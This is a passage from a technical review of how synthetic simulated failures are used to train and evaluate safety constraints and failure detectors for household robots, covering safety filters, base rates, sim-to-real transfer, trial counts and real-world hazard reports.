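where the maximum is over all the actions the robot could take. V(s) is the lowest h that the robot will encounter from now on if it acts as safely as possible.

Suppose the arm is moving towards the column at 3 cm per step and can slow down by at most 1 cm per step. If it brakes as hard as it can, it moves another 2 cm, then 1 cm, and then stops. The table compares braking from 2 cm away with braking from 4 cm away.

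| Steps after braking starts | h, from 2 cm | V, from 2 cm | h, from 4 cm | V, from 4 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The values are easiest to calculate from the bottom row upwards, because each V is the smaller of the h in its own row and the V in the row below. When the arm brakes too late, the −1 at the end carries back to the start, so the starting state gets a negative value without anyone labelling it as dangerous. The cup is still 2 cm clear of the column at that point, but no action can prevent the violation, so even the best next state has a negative value.

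With camera images there are far too many states to calculate V exactly. Tabbara and colleagues therefore train a neural network called a critic, Q(s,a), which estimates how safe it is to take action a in state s and then act as safely as possible. They train it towards the target

(1 − γ) h(s) + γ min{h(s), max Q(next s, a)}.

The target equals the current h when γ is 0 and approaches the recursion for V as γ approaches 1. Training starts with γ = 0.5, so the critic learns about immediate danger before distant danger.

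The critic learns by trial and error in simulated scenes separate from the 5,000 recorded trajectories, which served only to test the VLMs. The simulator computes h as the distance between the arm and the nearest forbidden object, minus a 2 cm margin. The critic therefore learns from accurate labels and unlimited harmless collisions, so the results don't show that an engineer could fit one to a fixed batch of generated accidents or to labels from a VLM.

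### One filter for many constraints

The filter receives its constraint as an instruction, such as "avoid the wine bottle". If the critic rates the robot's proposed action as too dangerous, the filter tries variations and chooses the one closest to the original that the critic rates as safe. Tabbara and colleagues tested it in 50 simulated scenes per task. In the block tasks, the constraint was the order in which the robot had to pick up coloured blocks, and the unfiltered controller always started with the wrong block.

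| Task and measure | No filter | Filter with exact positions | Filter with camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block: success | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: collisions | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| Stacking three blocks: correct order | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Stacking three blocks: success | 0% | 48% | 52% |
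| Stacking four blocks: correct order | 0% | 94% | 64% |
| Stacking four blocks: success | 0% | 14% | 0% |

The filter clearly changes the robot's behaviour, but nearly half of the block-moving runs still ended in a collision, even when the filter received exact positions. In the wiping task with cameras, it reduced collisions modestly but prevented the robot from doing most of its cleaning. The version tested also took about 220 milliseconds per step, more than four times what the robot's control rate allows, so the simulator had to pause while the filter ran.

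To check whether the filter was following the instruction or just avoiding everything, the researchers put one forbidden and one permitted object in each scene and steered the arm towards each in turn. In the block-moving scenes, the arm touched the permitted object in 74% of runs and the forbidden one in 26%. With objects that the filter hadn't been trained on, such as a moka pot, the figures were 60% and 52%. That 8-point difference could easily be chance in a test of this size. In the wiping scenes, the difference shrank less with unfamiliar objects, from 18 percentage points to 14.

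Unfamiliar colours caused less trouble. When the three-block task used new colours, the robot kept the correct order in 82% of runs. When two objects had the same colour and differed only in shape, the figure fell to 62%. With two movable objects, choosing at random would give the correct order about half the time, so the evidence that the filter recognises shapes is weak. All of these tests also used familiar kinds of rule, and a filter trained to avoid objects, for example, has not learned to keep a cup level.

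### When most alarms are false

The mix of safe and unsafe runs in a generated collection is nothing like the mix in a home. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of unsafe runs and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. If a share p of all runs is unsafe, the share of its alarms that are correct is

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)).

The result depends heavily on p. The table uses figures from this section, but some count whole runs, while others count single frames or individual rule checks.

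| Source of the assumed share | Unsafe | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The 5,000 trajectories | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| The balanced VLM test | 50% | 95% |
| Trained policies in RoboCasa | 6.6% | 57% |
| Human demonstrations in RoboCasa | 0.73% | 12% |
| One run in a thousand | 0.1% | 1.9% |

If 10 of 10,000 runs were unsafe, the detector would catch nine or ten of them and interrupt about 500 harmless runs. It would raise more false alarms if it checked every moment separately. At 20 checks per second, a 30-second chore involves 600 checks, so a 5% false alarm rate means about 30 needless interventions.

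An engineer can correct for the difference during training by **reweighting** the examples. Each class gets a weight equal to its share in the home divided by its share in the training set. If 88.6% of the training runs are unsafe but only 0.1% of runs in the home are, each unsafe run gets a weight of 0.001/0.886, or about 0.0011, and each safe run gets 0.999/0.114, or about 8.8.

Alternatively, the engineer can leave the training unchanged and **move the threshold**. This requires a detector whose scores are accurate probabilities for the training mix. The engineer converts the score to odds and divides by the ratio of the two weights, about 7,760. A score of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, then becomes a probability of 1.3% in the home.

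That could still be a good reason to stop. If a wet laptop is 500 times as bad as a needless interruption, the robot should stop whenever the probability of harm is above about 0.2%, which corresponds to a score of roughly 94% on the original scale. The engineer has to decide explicitly how much worse the harm is than the interruption, because otherwise the generator's mix of runs determines it by accident.

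Neither correction makes the detector better at telling safe runs from unsafe ones. If one run in 1,000 is unsafe, the detector would have to reduce its false alarms from one in 20 safe runs to about one in 1,050, while still catching 95% of unsafe runs, for half of its alarms to be correct.

Both corrections also rely on safe runs in the home resembling those in the training set. The collection by Tabbara and colleagues has only about 570 safe runs, all in scenes with obstacles placed to cause trouble. Multiplying their weight by 8.8 doesn't make them more like ordinary runs in a kitchen. Generating more safe runs, in more varied scenes, is a better use of the simulator.

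### Near misses

Suppose the training set contains spills over the middle of the laptop, 15 cm inside its edge, and safe runs that pass 30 cm outside. A boundary anywhere in the 45 cm between them fits the data perfectly. Another thousand spills there wouldn't narrow that range, but one spill 1 cm outside the edge and one safe run 3 cm outside would reduce it to 2 cm. The matched pairs in scripted scenes are useful for the same reason.

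*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) shows what can happen when such examples are scarce. At each decision, a VLA policy generated 16 short action sequences. The simulator ran each sequence and labelled it unsafe if, for example, it pushed an unrelated object more than 5 mm or tilted a carried object too far. Bolla then trained six critics on labels from 46,202 decisions.

Five of the six critics received the proposed actions, and the sixth received only the state. When they compared a random unsafe example with a random safe one from any decision, the five ranked the pair correctly 78% to 86% of the time, and the sixth also reached 86%. When the five compared actions at the same decision, they were right only 55% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had learned which situations were dangerous but hardly anything about how to choose between actions, which a safety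 filter has to do.

The training data probably explains part of this. Only 1,641 of the decisions, less than 4%, had both safe and unsafe options. For all the others, a critic could predict the label without considering the action. Using all of the mixed decisions instead of a quarter improved the ranking slightly but didn't make the critics detectably better at picking a safe action. Giving the mixed decisions more weight didn't help either. Bolla suggests that adding distinct examples might help, but nobody has tested this on these critics yet.

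Engineers can produce such examples deliberately by rewinding a simulated run to just before the first violation the monitor detected, trying many different actions from that state, and keeping the state if some actions cause harm and others don't. This takes more computation than collecting another gross accident, but each example gives the learner much more information.

Peng and colleagues found a similar limit with good demonstrations. When they increased the number per task from 8 to 40, π0.5 still almost never put an object away in a drawer safely. They suggest collecting near-failures and recoveries instead of more of the same successes. Their weakest policies broke the rules almost as soon as the robot touched anything, while stronger ones often got partway through the task first, so a constraint fitted to a weak policy's failures will mostly reflect what goes wrong at first contact.

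### Shortcuts in the labels

Bolla's sixth critic is also an easy test for artefacts. If a classifier scores just as well without the information that should determine the answer, it is relying on something else. An engineer could similarly mask the laptop in the images and check whether the classifier still predicts the spills. If it does, the generator may have used a particular lighting, camera angle or starting pose for its unsafe runs.

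A correct monitor can produce misleading labels too. In the RoboCasa tasks, raw food is often touching plates and boards when the run begins, so a robot that follows the demonstrated method will break the contamination rule because of how the designers set up the scene. Huang and colleagues treat these violations as a property of the benchmark and keep them separate from violations of the other rules. If an engineer mixed them into a training set, raw meat could become the same kind of false clue as the knife in the scripted scenes.

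Another check is to train the classifier on failures from one generator and test it on failures from another. A classifier that learned to recognise spills from deliberately opened grippers should also recognise a spill caused by a weak motor. If its accuracy drops sharply, it has probably learned patterns specific to the first generator.

### A robot that won't work

Too many negative examples can make a robot refuse ordinary work even if every label is correct. Suppose that, at some distance from the laptop, one pass in 100 ends in a spill. If the generator produces a hundred times as many spills as occur naturally, about half of the training examples at that distance are spills. A classifier with a 50% cut-off may then forbid the whole area, although 99% of real passes through it would be harmless. Several constraints like this could leave no route across the table.

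A robot can also appear safe by doing nothing. Before training on the household tasks, the policies that Peng and colleagues tested broke no rules in 78% to 83% of their runs, but they completed less than 2% of the tasks. In at least half of the runs without violations, the robot never touched a relevant object. When it did touch one, it broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time. A constraint that keeps the robot still would appear just as safe, so its evaluation should include the success rate and the violation rate among runs in which the robot did something.

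Prompting for caution can have a similar effect. Huang and colleagues gave a version of NVIDIA's GR00T policy a long list of safety instructions. Its success rate fell from 43.9% to 6.9%, while the share of runs with a violation fell only from 71.8% to 65.1%.

Safety filters can fail this way even without too many negative examples. In the wiping task, the robot tended to jitter in front of an obstacle because its controller kept proposing the same blocked movement. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this to combining a fixed plan with a filter that considers only safety. A controller that could plan a path around the obstacle might fix the problem, but a better constraint wouldn't.

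More accurate predictions let the filter prevent violations with much less interference in the task. When Bolla replaced the learned critics with an exact copy of the simulator, the filter changed π0.5's actions at only 4.9% of decisions on a set of longer LIBERO tasks. Runs without a violation rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, and task success fell from 88% to 83%. That filter needed the exact state of every object, and it took five to eight seconds to choose an alternative whenever it predicted a violation.

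## Whether lessons from simulated failures carry over to real robots

Bolla's most accurate filter relied on an exact copy of the simulator, but no simulator copies a real kitchen exactly. A constraint learned from simulated failures therefore has to work despite the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how something behaves in simulation and on a physical robot. Researchers have measured this gap many times for task success, a few times for task failures, and rarely for harm.

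### Four different gaps

Suppose a detector trained on simulated spills monitors a real robot that is carrying a full cup past a laptop. It could go wrong for any of these reasons:

| Gap | What differs from the simulation | Example with the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | How the robot and the objects move | The real handle is wet, so the cup slips during a motion that was safe in simulation |
| Appearance | What the sensors record | Glare hides the surface of the water from the camera |
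| Situations | Which things go wrong, and how often | The training set is full of dropped cups, but this robot mostly bumps into things |
| Verdict | Which label the same event gets | The simulator ignores a few drops on the keyboard, and they short-circuit it |

Each gap between simulation and reality needs its own remedy. Photorealistic rendering doesn't help a simulator model how slippery a wet handle is, and a simulator with perfect physics can still produce a different mix of accidents from the one that occurs in real homes.

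### A detector that rejects good runs

Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *I-FailSense*, trained versions of a failure detector on simulated examples, real examples and a mixture of both, then tested each version on real footage. The failures in these examples are mismatches between the instruction and the robot's action, not accidents. To create the simulated examples, they paired half of a set of successful recordings from CALVIN, which has 34 simulated tabletop tasks, with the instruction for a similar task. For example, a robot turns a pink cube to the right when the instruction is to turn it left. They made the real examples in the same way from DROID, a collection of real robot demonstrations, and used 6,000 for training and 276 for testing.

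The detector is PaliGemma2, a small VLM first trained on the simulated examples. Three small classifiers, added afterwards to different layers of the model, each have one vote on whether the run succeeded, and the VLM's own answer counts as two votes. The versions of the detector differed only in the training data for the three classifiers.

The table gives results on real footage, with one-camera results before the slash and two-camera results after it. Recall is the share of actual successes that the detector accepts, precision is the share of accepted runs that were successes, and F1 combines the two. The last column can be calculated from accuracy and recall because half of the test clips are mismatches.

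| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Mismatches caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained for this | 55% / 58% | 84% / 81% | 12% / 21% | 0.20 / 0.33 | 98% / 95% |
| PaliGemma2, untrained for this | 54% / 51% | 53% / 51% | 70% / 75% | 0.60 / 0.61 | 38% / 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, untrained for this | 69% / 75% | 83% / 86% | 48% / 60% | 0.61 / 0.71 | 90% / 91% |
| I-FailSense, simulated examples | 56% / 62% | 63% / 80% | 29% / 32% | 0.40 / 0.46 | 83% / 92% |
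| I-FailSense, both | 66% / 68% | 71% / 78% | 54% / 51% | 0.61 / 0.62 | 78% / 86% |
| I-FailSense, real examples | 71% / 74% | 75% / 77% | 63% / 70% | 0.69 / 0.73 | 79% / 79% |

With two cameras, training on simulated failures raised PaliGemma2's accuracy from 51% to 62% but cut its recall by about 0.4. Mixing in real examples reduced the drop in recall to 0.23. The version whose classifiers were trained only on real examples did best of the three, but it only matched Qwen2.5-VL, a larger model with no training for the task.

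Grislain and colleagues interpret the lost recall as difficulty in recognizing real failures, but they define recall as the share of real successes the detector accepts. The version trained on simulation caught 92% of the mismatches and rejected 68% of the good runs, so it treated most real footage as failure. Rejecting good runs is safer than missing failures, but a monitor that interrupts two good runs out of three would be too disruptive to use.

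The same version was 88% accurate on new simulated clips. Real rooms look more cluttered, which probably explains part of the drop to 62%. But the tasks changed too, so the test can't separate the effect of appearance from the effect of different situations. All three versions began with the same simulated training, so the comparison doesn't show how a detector trained only on real failures would perform.

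This bias also makes another of their results harder to interpret. Their detector flagged 89% of simulated failures made with the FailGen method, compared with 70% for AHA, which had trained on such failures. That test contained no successes, so a detector that treats unfamiliar footage as failure would score very well.

Synthetic failures seem to help more when they start from real footage, as with the edited recordings that Pacaud and colleagues used and the generated clips in *FailureGen*. The *FailureGen* clips came from the same industrial task as the test recordings.

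Another option is to use real images only to train the part of the system that predicts risk. *SafeLoop* (2026) describes a risk predictor trained on labelled real images and a separate program, trained entirely in simulation, that decides when the robot should back up to a safe point. The second program receives a short summary of the risk instead of the image. In 25 runs on each of three real tasks, hazards fell by about 78% on average, with no loss of task success. This is good evidence that the decision about when to retreat can transfer from simulation, but the robot still needed real examples to recognize danger.

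### Getting the physics right

Measuring a real object's properties narrows the dynamics gap but doesn't close it. For *Manipulation Planning Among Movable Obstacles Using Physics-Based Adaptive Motion Primitives* (2021), researchers tilted a table until the objects on it began to slide, calculated the friction from the angle and entered it in their simulator. They then ran 39 plans on a real robot, all of which had satisfied the constraints on touching and moving obstacles in simulation. Seven (18%) violated a constraint in reality.

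A more recent test with a navigation robot had a similar result. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) reports that simulation predicted about 67% of the perturbations that sent the physical robot out of bounds. Another 28 perturbations looked harmless in simulation but made the physical robot fail, so a safety training set labeled from simulation would mark them as safe.

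The physics doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, though. *FactoryNet* (2026) describes a detector, trained only in simulation, that uses a real arm's motor current to detect an abnormal payload. Before calibration, it ranked a faulty example above a normal one 61% of the time (guessing would give 50%). After the researchers calibrated the simulator to that fault on that robot, this rose to 91–98%. A detector that used joint position errors improved only when the simulator also reproduced the real data recorder's timing. One interpretation in the paper is that a detector transfers when the simulator reproduces the physics behind the signal it uses. If so, a slip detector that measures grip force would need accurate friction but not realistic lighting.

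Calibrating the simulator on recordings of real accidents can go wrong, as Dao and Fern (2026) explain in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*. Their method adjusts a simulator until the joint positions, speeds and commands have the same overall distribution as on the real robot. With less than five minutes of real data, they reduced the drift of a four-legged robot with a spring tied to one leg from about 2 m to under half a metre over four-second walks.

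Then they tried the method on a humanoid that fell over whenever it walked backwards. They describe two problems with the recordings:

- Falls are chaotic. Once the robot is unstable, it can fall in many different ways, so the recordings have no stable pattern to match.
- The optimizer can match a fall with any settings that make the simulated robot fall, however implausible they are. A policy retrained in that simulator then learns to cope with physics that doesn't exist.

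This account describes one failed attempt at walking, not a controlled experiment on household tasks, but a cup bouncing off a table is chaotic in much the same way. It would be better to calibrate on what happens just before the accident, such as how the cup starts to slide between the fingers. The fault in *FactoryNet* was probably easier to use because an arm with the wrong payload behaves similarly every time.

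### Different robots have different accidents

Even with perfect physics, a training set can contain the wrong accidents. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, ran seven VLA policies through the same 68 simulated pick-and-place scenes. None of them completed a single one, but they failed in different ways:

| Policy | Missed grasps | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6, with further training | 68 | 0 |
| π₀ | 68 | 0 |
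| OpenVLA | 68 | 0 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 8 |
| Octo-Small | 60 | 8 |
| Octo-Base | 55 | 13 |
| SmolVLA | 2 | 66 |

The mix of failures depends on the policy as well as the home, and it can change when the developer updates the policy. π₀'s failures included no collisions, so a constraint trained on them would be of little use to a robot running SmolVLA. Further training eliminated GR00T's eight collisions but produced no successes.

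The type of gripper also affects which failures a simulation produces. With a scripted controller, an arm with two fingers lost its grip in 27% of its failed runs. An arm with a suction gripper never did, because the simulated gripper fixes the object in place on contact. A real suction cup can lose its grip, but the simulated suction runs would contain no examples of that.

The exact proportions in the table probably don't mean much. Kim suspects that SmolVLA's collisions come from a mismatch in the scale of its movements, and policies that fail even the easiest scenes are clearly far from the conditions they were trained on. Any contact with an object other than the target, however gentle, also counts as a collision. The tests were all in simulation, and nobody has checked whether the same policies fail in the same proportions on real arms.

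One way to get the right accidents is to start from a failure that the robot has actually had. Huang, Alvina and colleagues (2025), in *Fail2Progress*, do this with a robot that predicts how each action will change the relations between objects, such as "the capsule is inside the cup":

1. **Detect the failure.** After each action, the robot compares the relations it observes with those it predicted. A mismatch counts as a failure.
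2. **Rebuild the scene.** A program turns the depth camera's measurements into simple shapes, such as boxes and drawers, and repeats the action in simulation. If the simulated result matches the real one, the robot's prediction was wrong. Otherwise, the program attributes the failure to the sim-to-real gap.
3. **Generate 20 variants.** The objects move to new positions that preserve their original relations, and the program chooses actions whose results the robot's model is least certain about.
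4. **Retrain the model** on what happens in the simulated variants.

In simulated tests of organizing a table, adding 20 training examples relevant to the failure raised the model's success rate from 11% to 86%. Adding 2,000 unrelated examples raised it only to 16%. On the real robot, the retrained model succeeded about 80% of the time in ten trials for each number of objects tested.

The method depends on good depth measurements. Adding random noise to the real measurements increased the difference between the robot's predictions for the rebuilt scene and the real one, and lowered the success rate. Depth cameras often measure glass and water poorly, so a wine glass or a full cup would be difficult for the method.

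For safety, the bigger limitation is that the method learns only from failures the simulator can reproduce. It doesn't correct failures caused by the sim-to-real gap. The failures in these tests were also task failures, such as leaving a bag of groceries on the floor instead of the table. The robot would have to spill something before it could use the method to learn to avoid spills, and the researchers have not yet tested the method with liquids.

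### The same policies in simulation and on a real arm

The most direct evidence about harm comes from Peng and colleagues, who ran three of their trained policies both in simulation and on a real Franka arm. The tasks were to retrieve an object from clutter and to open a drawer without knocking anything over. They compared 12 combinations of policy and scene, running each 30 times in simulation and 30 times on the real arm.

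| Measure | Correlation between simulated and real rates |
|---|---|
| Task success | 0.91 |
| Task success without a violation | 0.88 |
| Violations | 0.09 |

A policy that completed more tasks in simulation usually completed more on the real arm, but its simulated violation rate did not predict its real one. With only 12 data points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the two violation rates is wide, from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

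Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer, but not how unsafe it is. The first claim seems too strong, because they rank policies by how often each one succeeds without a violation, which depends heavily on how often it succeeds at all. On violations alone, the policy that ranked higher in simulation also ranked higher on the real arm in only two of six cases.

Some of the disagreement may arise because a program checked the rules in simulation, while a person judged the real runs, as in the trials by Balaji and colleagues. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately. Chance also matters, because five violations in 30 runs are compatible with any true rate from about 6% to 35%.

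The type of accident did carry over to real robots. The GR00T policy sometimes knocked an object over before opening the drawer, both in simulation and on the real arm. The predicted behaviour also occurred in the Veo scenes that Choromanski and colleagues rebuilt with props. Simulation may therefore be more useful for identifying possible accidents than for estimating how often they will happen.

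Even for task success, simulated and real rates can differ widely despite a high correlation. In *SimFoundry* (2026), π₀ stacked dishes successfully in 100% of real runs but only 34% of simulated ones, although the simulation ranked the policies correctly. A correct ranking is enough to choose between two policies, but setting a safety filter's threshold requires knowing how likely the harm actually is.

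A policy can also behave differently in simulation and on a real robot even when its success rates are similar. *X2Real* (2026) describes a policy that moved a bowl and a spoon successfully in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot did it smoothly on the first try, while the simulated one needed several attempts, and each extra attempt next to a laptop would be another chance to knock something over.

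### A test that would settle a particular case

None of these studies can tell an engineer whether a certain constraint will work on a certain robot. A paired test could, by running the same scenes in simulation and with real props that are safe to damage:

1. **Define harm in the same way for both.** For spills, the real prop could be an empty laptop case with blotting paper under the keys. Weighing the paper before and after the run shows how much water got in, and the simulator can count the same quantity.
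2. **Match the starting positions.** *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes choosing the objects' positions in simulation first and rendering them from the real camera's viewpoint, which helps in lining up the two scenes.
3. **Let the accidents happen.** The constraint should record its warnings without stopping the robot, because otherwise nobody finds out whether a warning was correct. The test also needs scenes that were safe in simulation, since the most dangerous errors are among them.
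4. **Compare the results scene by scene**, separately for spills, drops, collisions and burns.

Comparing only the overall failure rates can be misleading. Suppose 10 of 100 scenes end in a spill in simulation, and 10 of the same 100 do in reality. The rates match, but if only one scene ends in a spill both times, the simulation predicted just one of the ten real spills, which is no better than picking ten scenes at random.

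Agreement between simulation and reality varies with the task, so it matters to score each type of failure separately. In *H2RBench* (2026), simulation ranked the tested methods in the same order as real-world trials for picking and placing, but agreed less well with reality for stacking, which depends more on precise contact. A good score for collisions may therefore be weak evidence that the simulation predicts spills.

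If the simulated and real results disagree, the engineer can look for the cause by removing one difference between the simulator and the real world at a time. Giving the detector the objects' exact positions removes most of the effect of differences in appearance. Replaying the real robot's recorded movements in the simulator shows whether the objects respond differently. Having one person label both sets of videos, without seeing the automatic labels, shows how much of the disagreement comes from how the videos were labeled.

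### How many trials are enough

If a robot completes n independent trials without a violation, its true violation rate p could still be above zero. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which is approximately

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

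| Trials without a violation | Violation rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Thirty clean runs, the number Peng and colleagues used for each combination, can't rule out a violation rate of 10%. To show that spills happen in less than 1% of runs, an engineer needs 300 clean ones. At two minutes per run, including resetting the scene, that takes ten hours, and each additional type of hazard takes another ten.

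The rule also applies to a detector's misses. To show that a detector misses fewer than 10% of real spills, testers need it to catch 30 out of 30. If the robot spills once in 100 runs, collecting 30 spills would take about 3,000 runs, so it makes sense to stage them, for example by overfilling the cup or loosening the grip. But staged spills may be easier to detect than natural ones, so the test should also include any natural ones that occur.

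Simulation can reduce the number of real trials if it agrees with reality often enough. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a method called prediction-powered inference, which corrects a large simulated sample with a small paired one. In its simplest form,

estimated real rate = simulated rate in the large sample + (real rate − simulated rate in the paired sample).

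Suppose 4% of 10,000 simulated runs end in a spill. In 100 scenes tested both in simulation and on a real robot, there are 5 simulated spills and 9 real ones, so the correction is 4 percentage points and the estimate is 8%. The method also gives a confidence interval, which is narrower than one from the real trials alone when simulated and real results tend to agree scene by scene. If they are unrelated, the 10,000 simulated runs don't help, and the simple correction is noisier than counting the real spills.

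These calculations all assume that the test scenes are a fair sample of the situations the robot will face. Three hundred runs without a failure at one table are evidence of how safely the robot works at that table, but a household robot will also work at the stove, at the sink and around people.

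## Which household hazards the synthetic sets miss

To test a robot on a fair sample of household situations, an engineer needs to know what goes wrong when robots work in homes, and nobody seems to have a systematic record of this. There are good statistics on how people get hurt at home, and scattered reports of robots hurting people, mostly in public places. Neither looks much like the generated accidents. Simulated robots spill, drop and break things or misuse appliances, while the real robots in these reports mostly hit bystanders or overheated.

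### Injuries at home without a robot

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) runs the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which collects emergency-department records from about 100 hospitals. These hospitals are a probability sample of the more than 5,000 US hospitals with emergency departments, and CPSC uses their records to estimate national injury totals. CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions* describes the injuries as "associated with (but not necessarily caused by)" consumer products.

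In 2024, about 4.5 million injuries involved the structure of a home, according to the National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries*. Stairs, ramps, landings and floors accounted for 69% of them. Adults over 65 and children under 5 had the highest injury rates on these surfaces.

These numbers are a poor guide to how often a robot would cause each kind of harm, because many of them are counts of people who accidentally hurt themselves. Someone who slips with a kitchen knife cuts their own hand, but a robot that slips scratches its gripper or cuts someone nearby. NEISS also covers only injuries treated in emergency departments, so it leaves out damage to property such as laptops, which is most of the damage that the generators simulate.

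NEISS would also be slow to reveal accidents caused by robots. For 2024, CPSC's *NEISS Data Highlights* estimates 48,521 horse-riding injuries from 954 recorded cases, so each case represents about 51 injuries. At that ratio, if household robots sent 100 people to hospital in a year, the sample would contain about two of them. In roughly one year out of seven, it would contain none by chance.

NEISS is more useful for showing who needs protection and where. If a robot leaves a toy on the stairs, somebody may trip over it an hour later, when the robot is in another room. If the recording ends when the robot lets go of the toy, the run counts as safe because the robot hasn't hit, spilled or broken anything. This could become a realistic problem fairly soon, because tidying is one of the two household chores that Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, judged closest to real use.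 Pu and colleagues drew on NEISS for their hazard videos but set them in the bedroom, bathroom, living room, dining room, study and balcony, leaving out the stairs and the kitchen.

### What real robots have done

The robots that people already own mostly clean floors and pools or mow lawns. Some have caused damage by overheating or catching fire, not by anything they did while working. CPSC's *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (2026) covers about 5,000 pool cleaners with batteries that can overheat. The company had received ten reports of overheating or fire, nine involving property damage and none involving injury. CPSC's *Aiper Seagull Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* (2025) covers about 32,660 pool cleaners with an adapter that can overheat.

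None of the generators described so far simulates a battery fire. FailBench can simulate a worn battery, but this only weakens the robot. Constraints on arm movement would not prevent such a fire, but a rule about where the robot may charge could limit the damage.

For floor vacuums there are occasional news stories, such as Crowe (2015), in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*. Reports about humanoid robots are more recent, and more of them involve injuries:

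- In Hubei, China, a humanoid performing martial arts at a museum kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth, according to the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026).
- In a shopping mall in Shaanxi, a dancing humanoid failed to detect a child, struck the child in the face and carried on dancing, as the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) describes.
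- In Chengdu, a humanoid collided with an elderly spectator and injured them, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026).
- In a Californian restaurant, someone accidentally switched a humanoid to a more vigorous dance while it was close to a table. It knocked plates and chopsticks to the floor, and a member of staff had to hold it from behind while trying to open its control app. Ngo (2026), in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao*, reported the incident.
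- A humanoid that had fallen over kicked a man in the nose as it tried to stand up. Futurism based its report on a video from social media.

An older case in the AI Incident Database involved a robot sold to families with young children. Someone had turned off its obstacle avoidance, and it smashed into a glass wall.

Engineers simulate failures such as an object slipping out of a gripper or a planner putting a dangerous object in a microwave, but neither caused the accidents in these reports. In Shaanxi and California, the robot performed a dance that would have been harmless in an empty room. A recovery movement hurt the man with the bloody nose, and most training sets would include that movement as an example of good behaviour. A constraint such as "no fast limb movements within reach of a person" could have prevented several of these accidents, but training one requires scenes that include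 people.

The reports are weak evidence of how often such incidents happen. The OECD's monitor summarises press coverage automatically, and the press is much more likely to report that a robot kicked a child than that it cracked a plate. The incidents also happened at shows, restaurants and similar places, not during chores at home. Existing failure collections, such as the runs Selvaraj and colleagues released, come from laboratories. Without a log of both accidents and hours of use, nobody can calculate an accident rate for household robots.

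Spills are one hazard that appears in both the synthetic and the real evidence. Rivière and Denain describe a humanoid that watered plants somewhat randomly, pouring water on the leaves and visibly spilling some on the floor. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which a real robot arm stopped quickly and spilled the water it was carrying.

### A kitchen without raw meat

Another way to find gaps is to compare a benchmark with written safety advice. The February 2026 audit in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* did this for SafeAgentBench's kitchen tasks. The researchers collected about 40 safety documents and had a language model draft formal rules from them and cite the sentences it used. Three experts then checked the 124 drafts and kept 92. Some of the rejected drafts described hazards the model invented.

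Food safety and chemical hazards account for 26 of the 92 rules, and the audit found neither subject in the benchmark. SafeAgentBench has a poisoning category, but its kitchen tasks include putting a mobile phone in the refrigerator and pouring wine into a trash can, both of which a robot can avoid without knowing what is poisonous.

Some of the gaps come from the simulator. AI2-THOR has no raw meat, children or pets, so it can't generate examples of a knife carrying bacteria from raw chicken to salad, or of a hot pan left within a toddler's reach. A designer can label a bottle as bleach in the simulator's data but can't change how the bottle looks. A program could use the label to check a rule about that bottle, but a classifier that works from camera images couldn't learn to tell it from a bottle of water.

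The absence of children and pets from the synthetic sets matters for compliance as well as training. ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, covers hazards to people and, where relevant, to domestic animals and property. As Tsai and colleagues note, it applies to "reasonably foreseeable use" as well as intended use. Foreseeable use surely includes a person pressing the wrong button.

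An experiment in the same paper suggests that the hazards in the benchmark overlap little with those in the safety documents. Without any rules, a language model's plans for the kitchen tasks contained a hazardous action 11.9% of the time, compared with 11.0% with rules from the documents and 1.0% with a short set of hand-written common-sense rules. Real safety advice therefore barely helped on this benchmark, and a good score is weak evidence that a robot would follow that advice. Some of the document rules may also not have matched the simulator's objects, which would make the overlap look smaller than it is.

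The researchers also relabeled tasks as unsafe if the robot microwaves a whole, unpeeled potato or tomato, because steam can make it explode. Yin and colleagues had used a potato as the safe counterpart to an exploding egg. A classifier trained on that pair would learn to label microwaving a potato as safe, and more data with the same label would not correct the error.

Describing scenes in text removes some of the simulator's limits. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) defines 41 causes of harm, including several to do with hygiene, and its scenes contain 96 objects on average, compared with about four in SafeAgentBench. Its simulator can mark food as expired by storing the word, but a real robot would have to detect that the food has expired, and an old carton of milk may look exactly like a fresh one.

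### A cord, a pitcher and a cloth

Tsai and colleagues argue that many household dangers depend on indirect links between objects or on what happened earlier. They illustrate this with thought experiments rather than records of real accidents.

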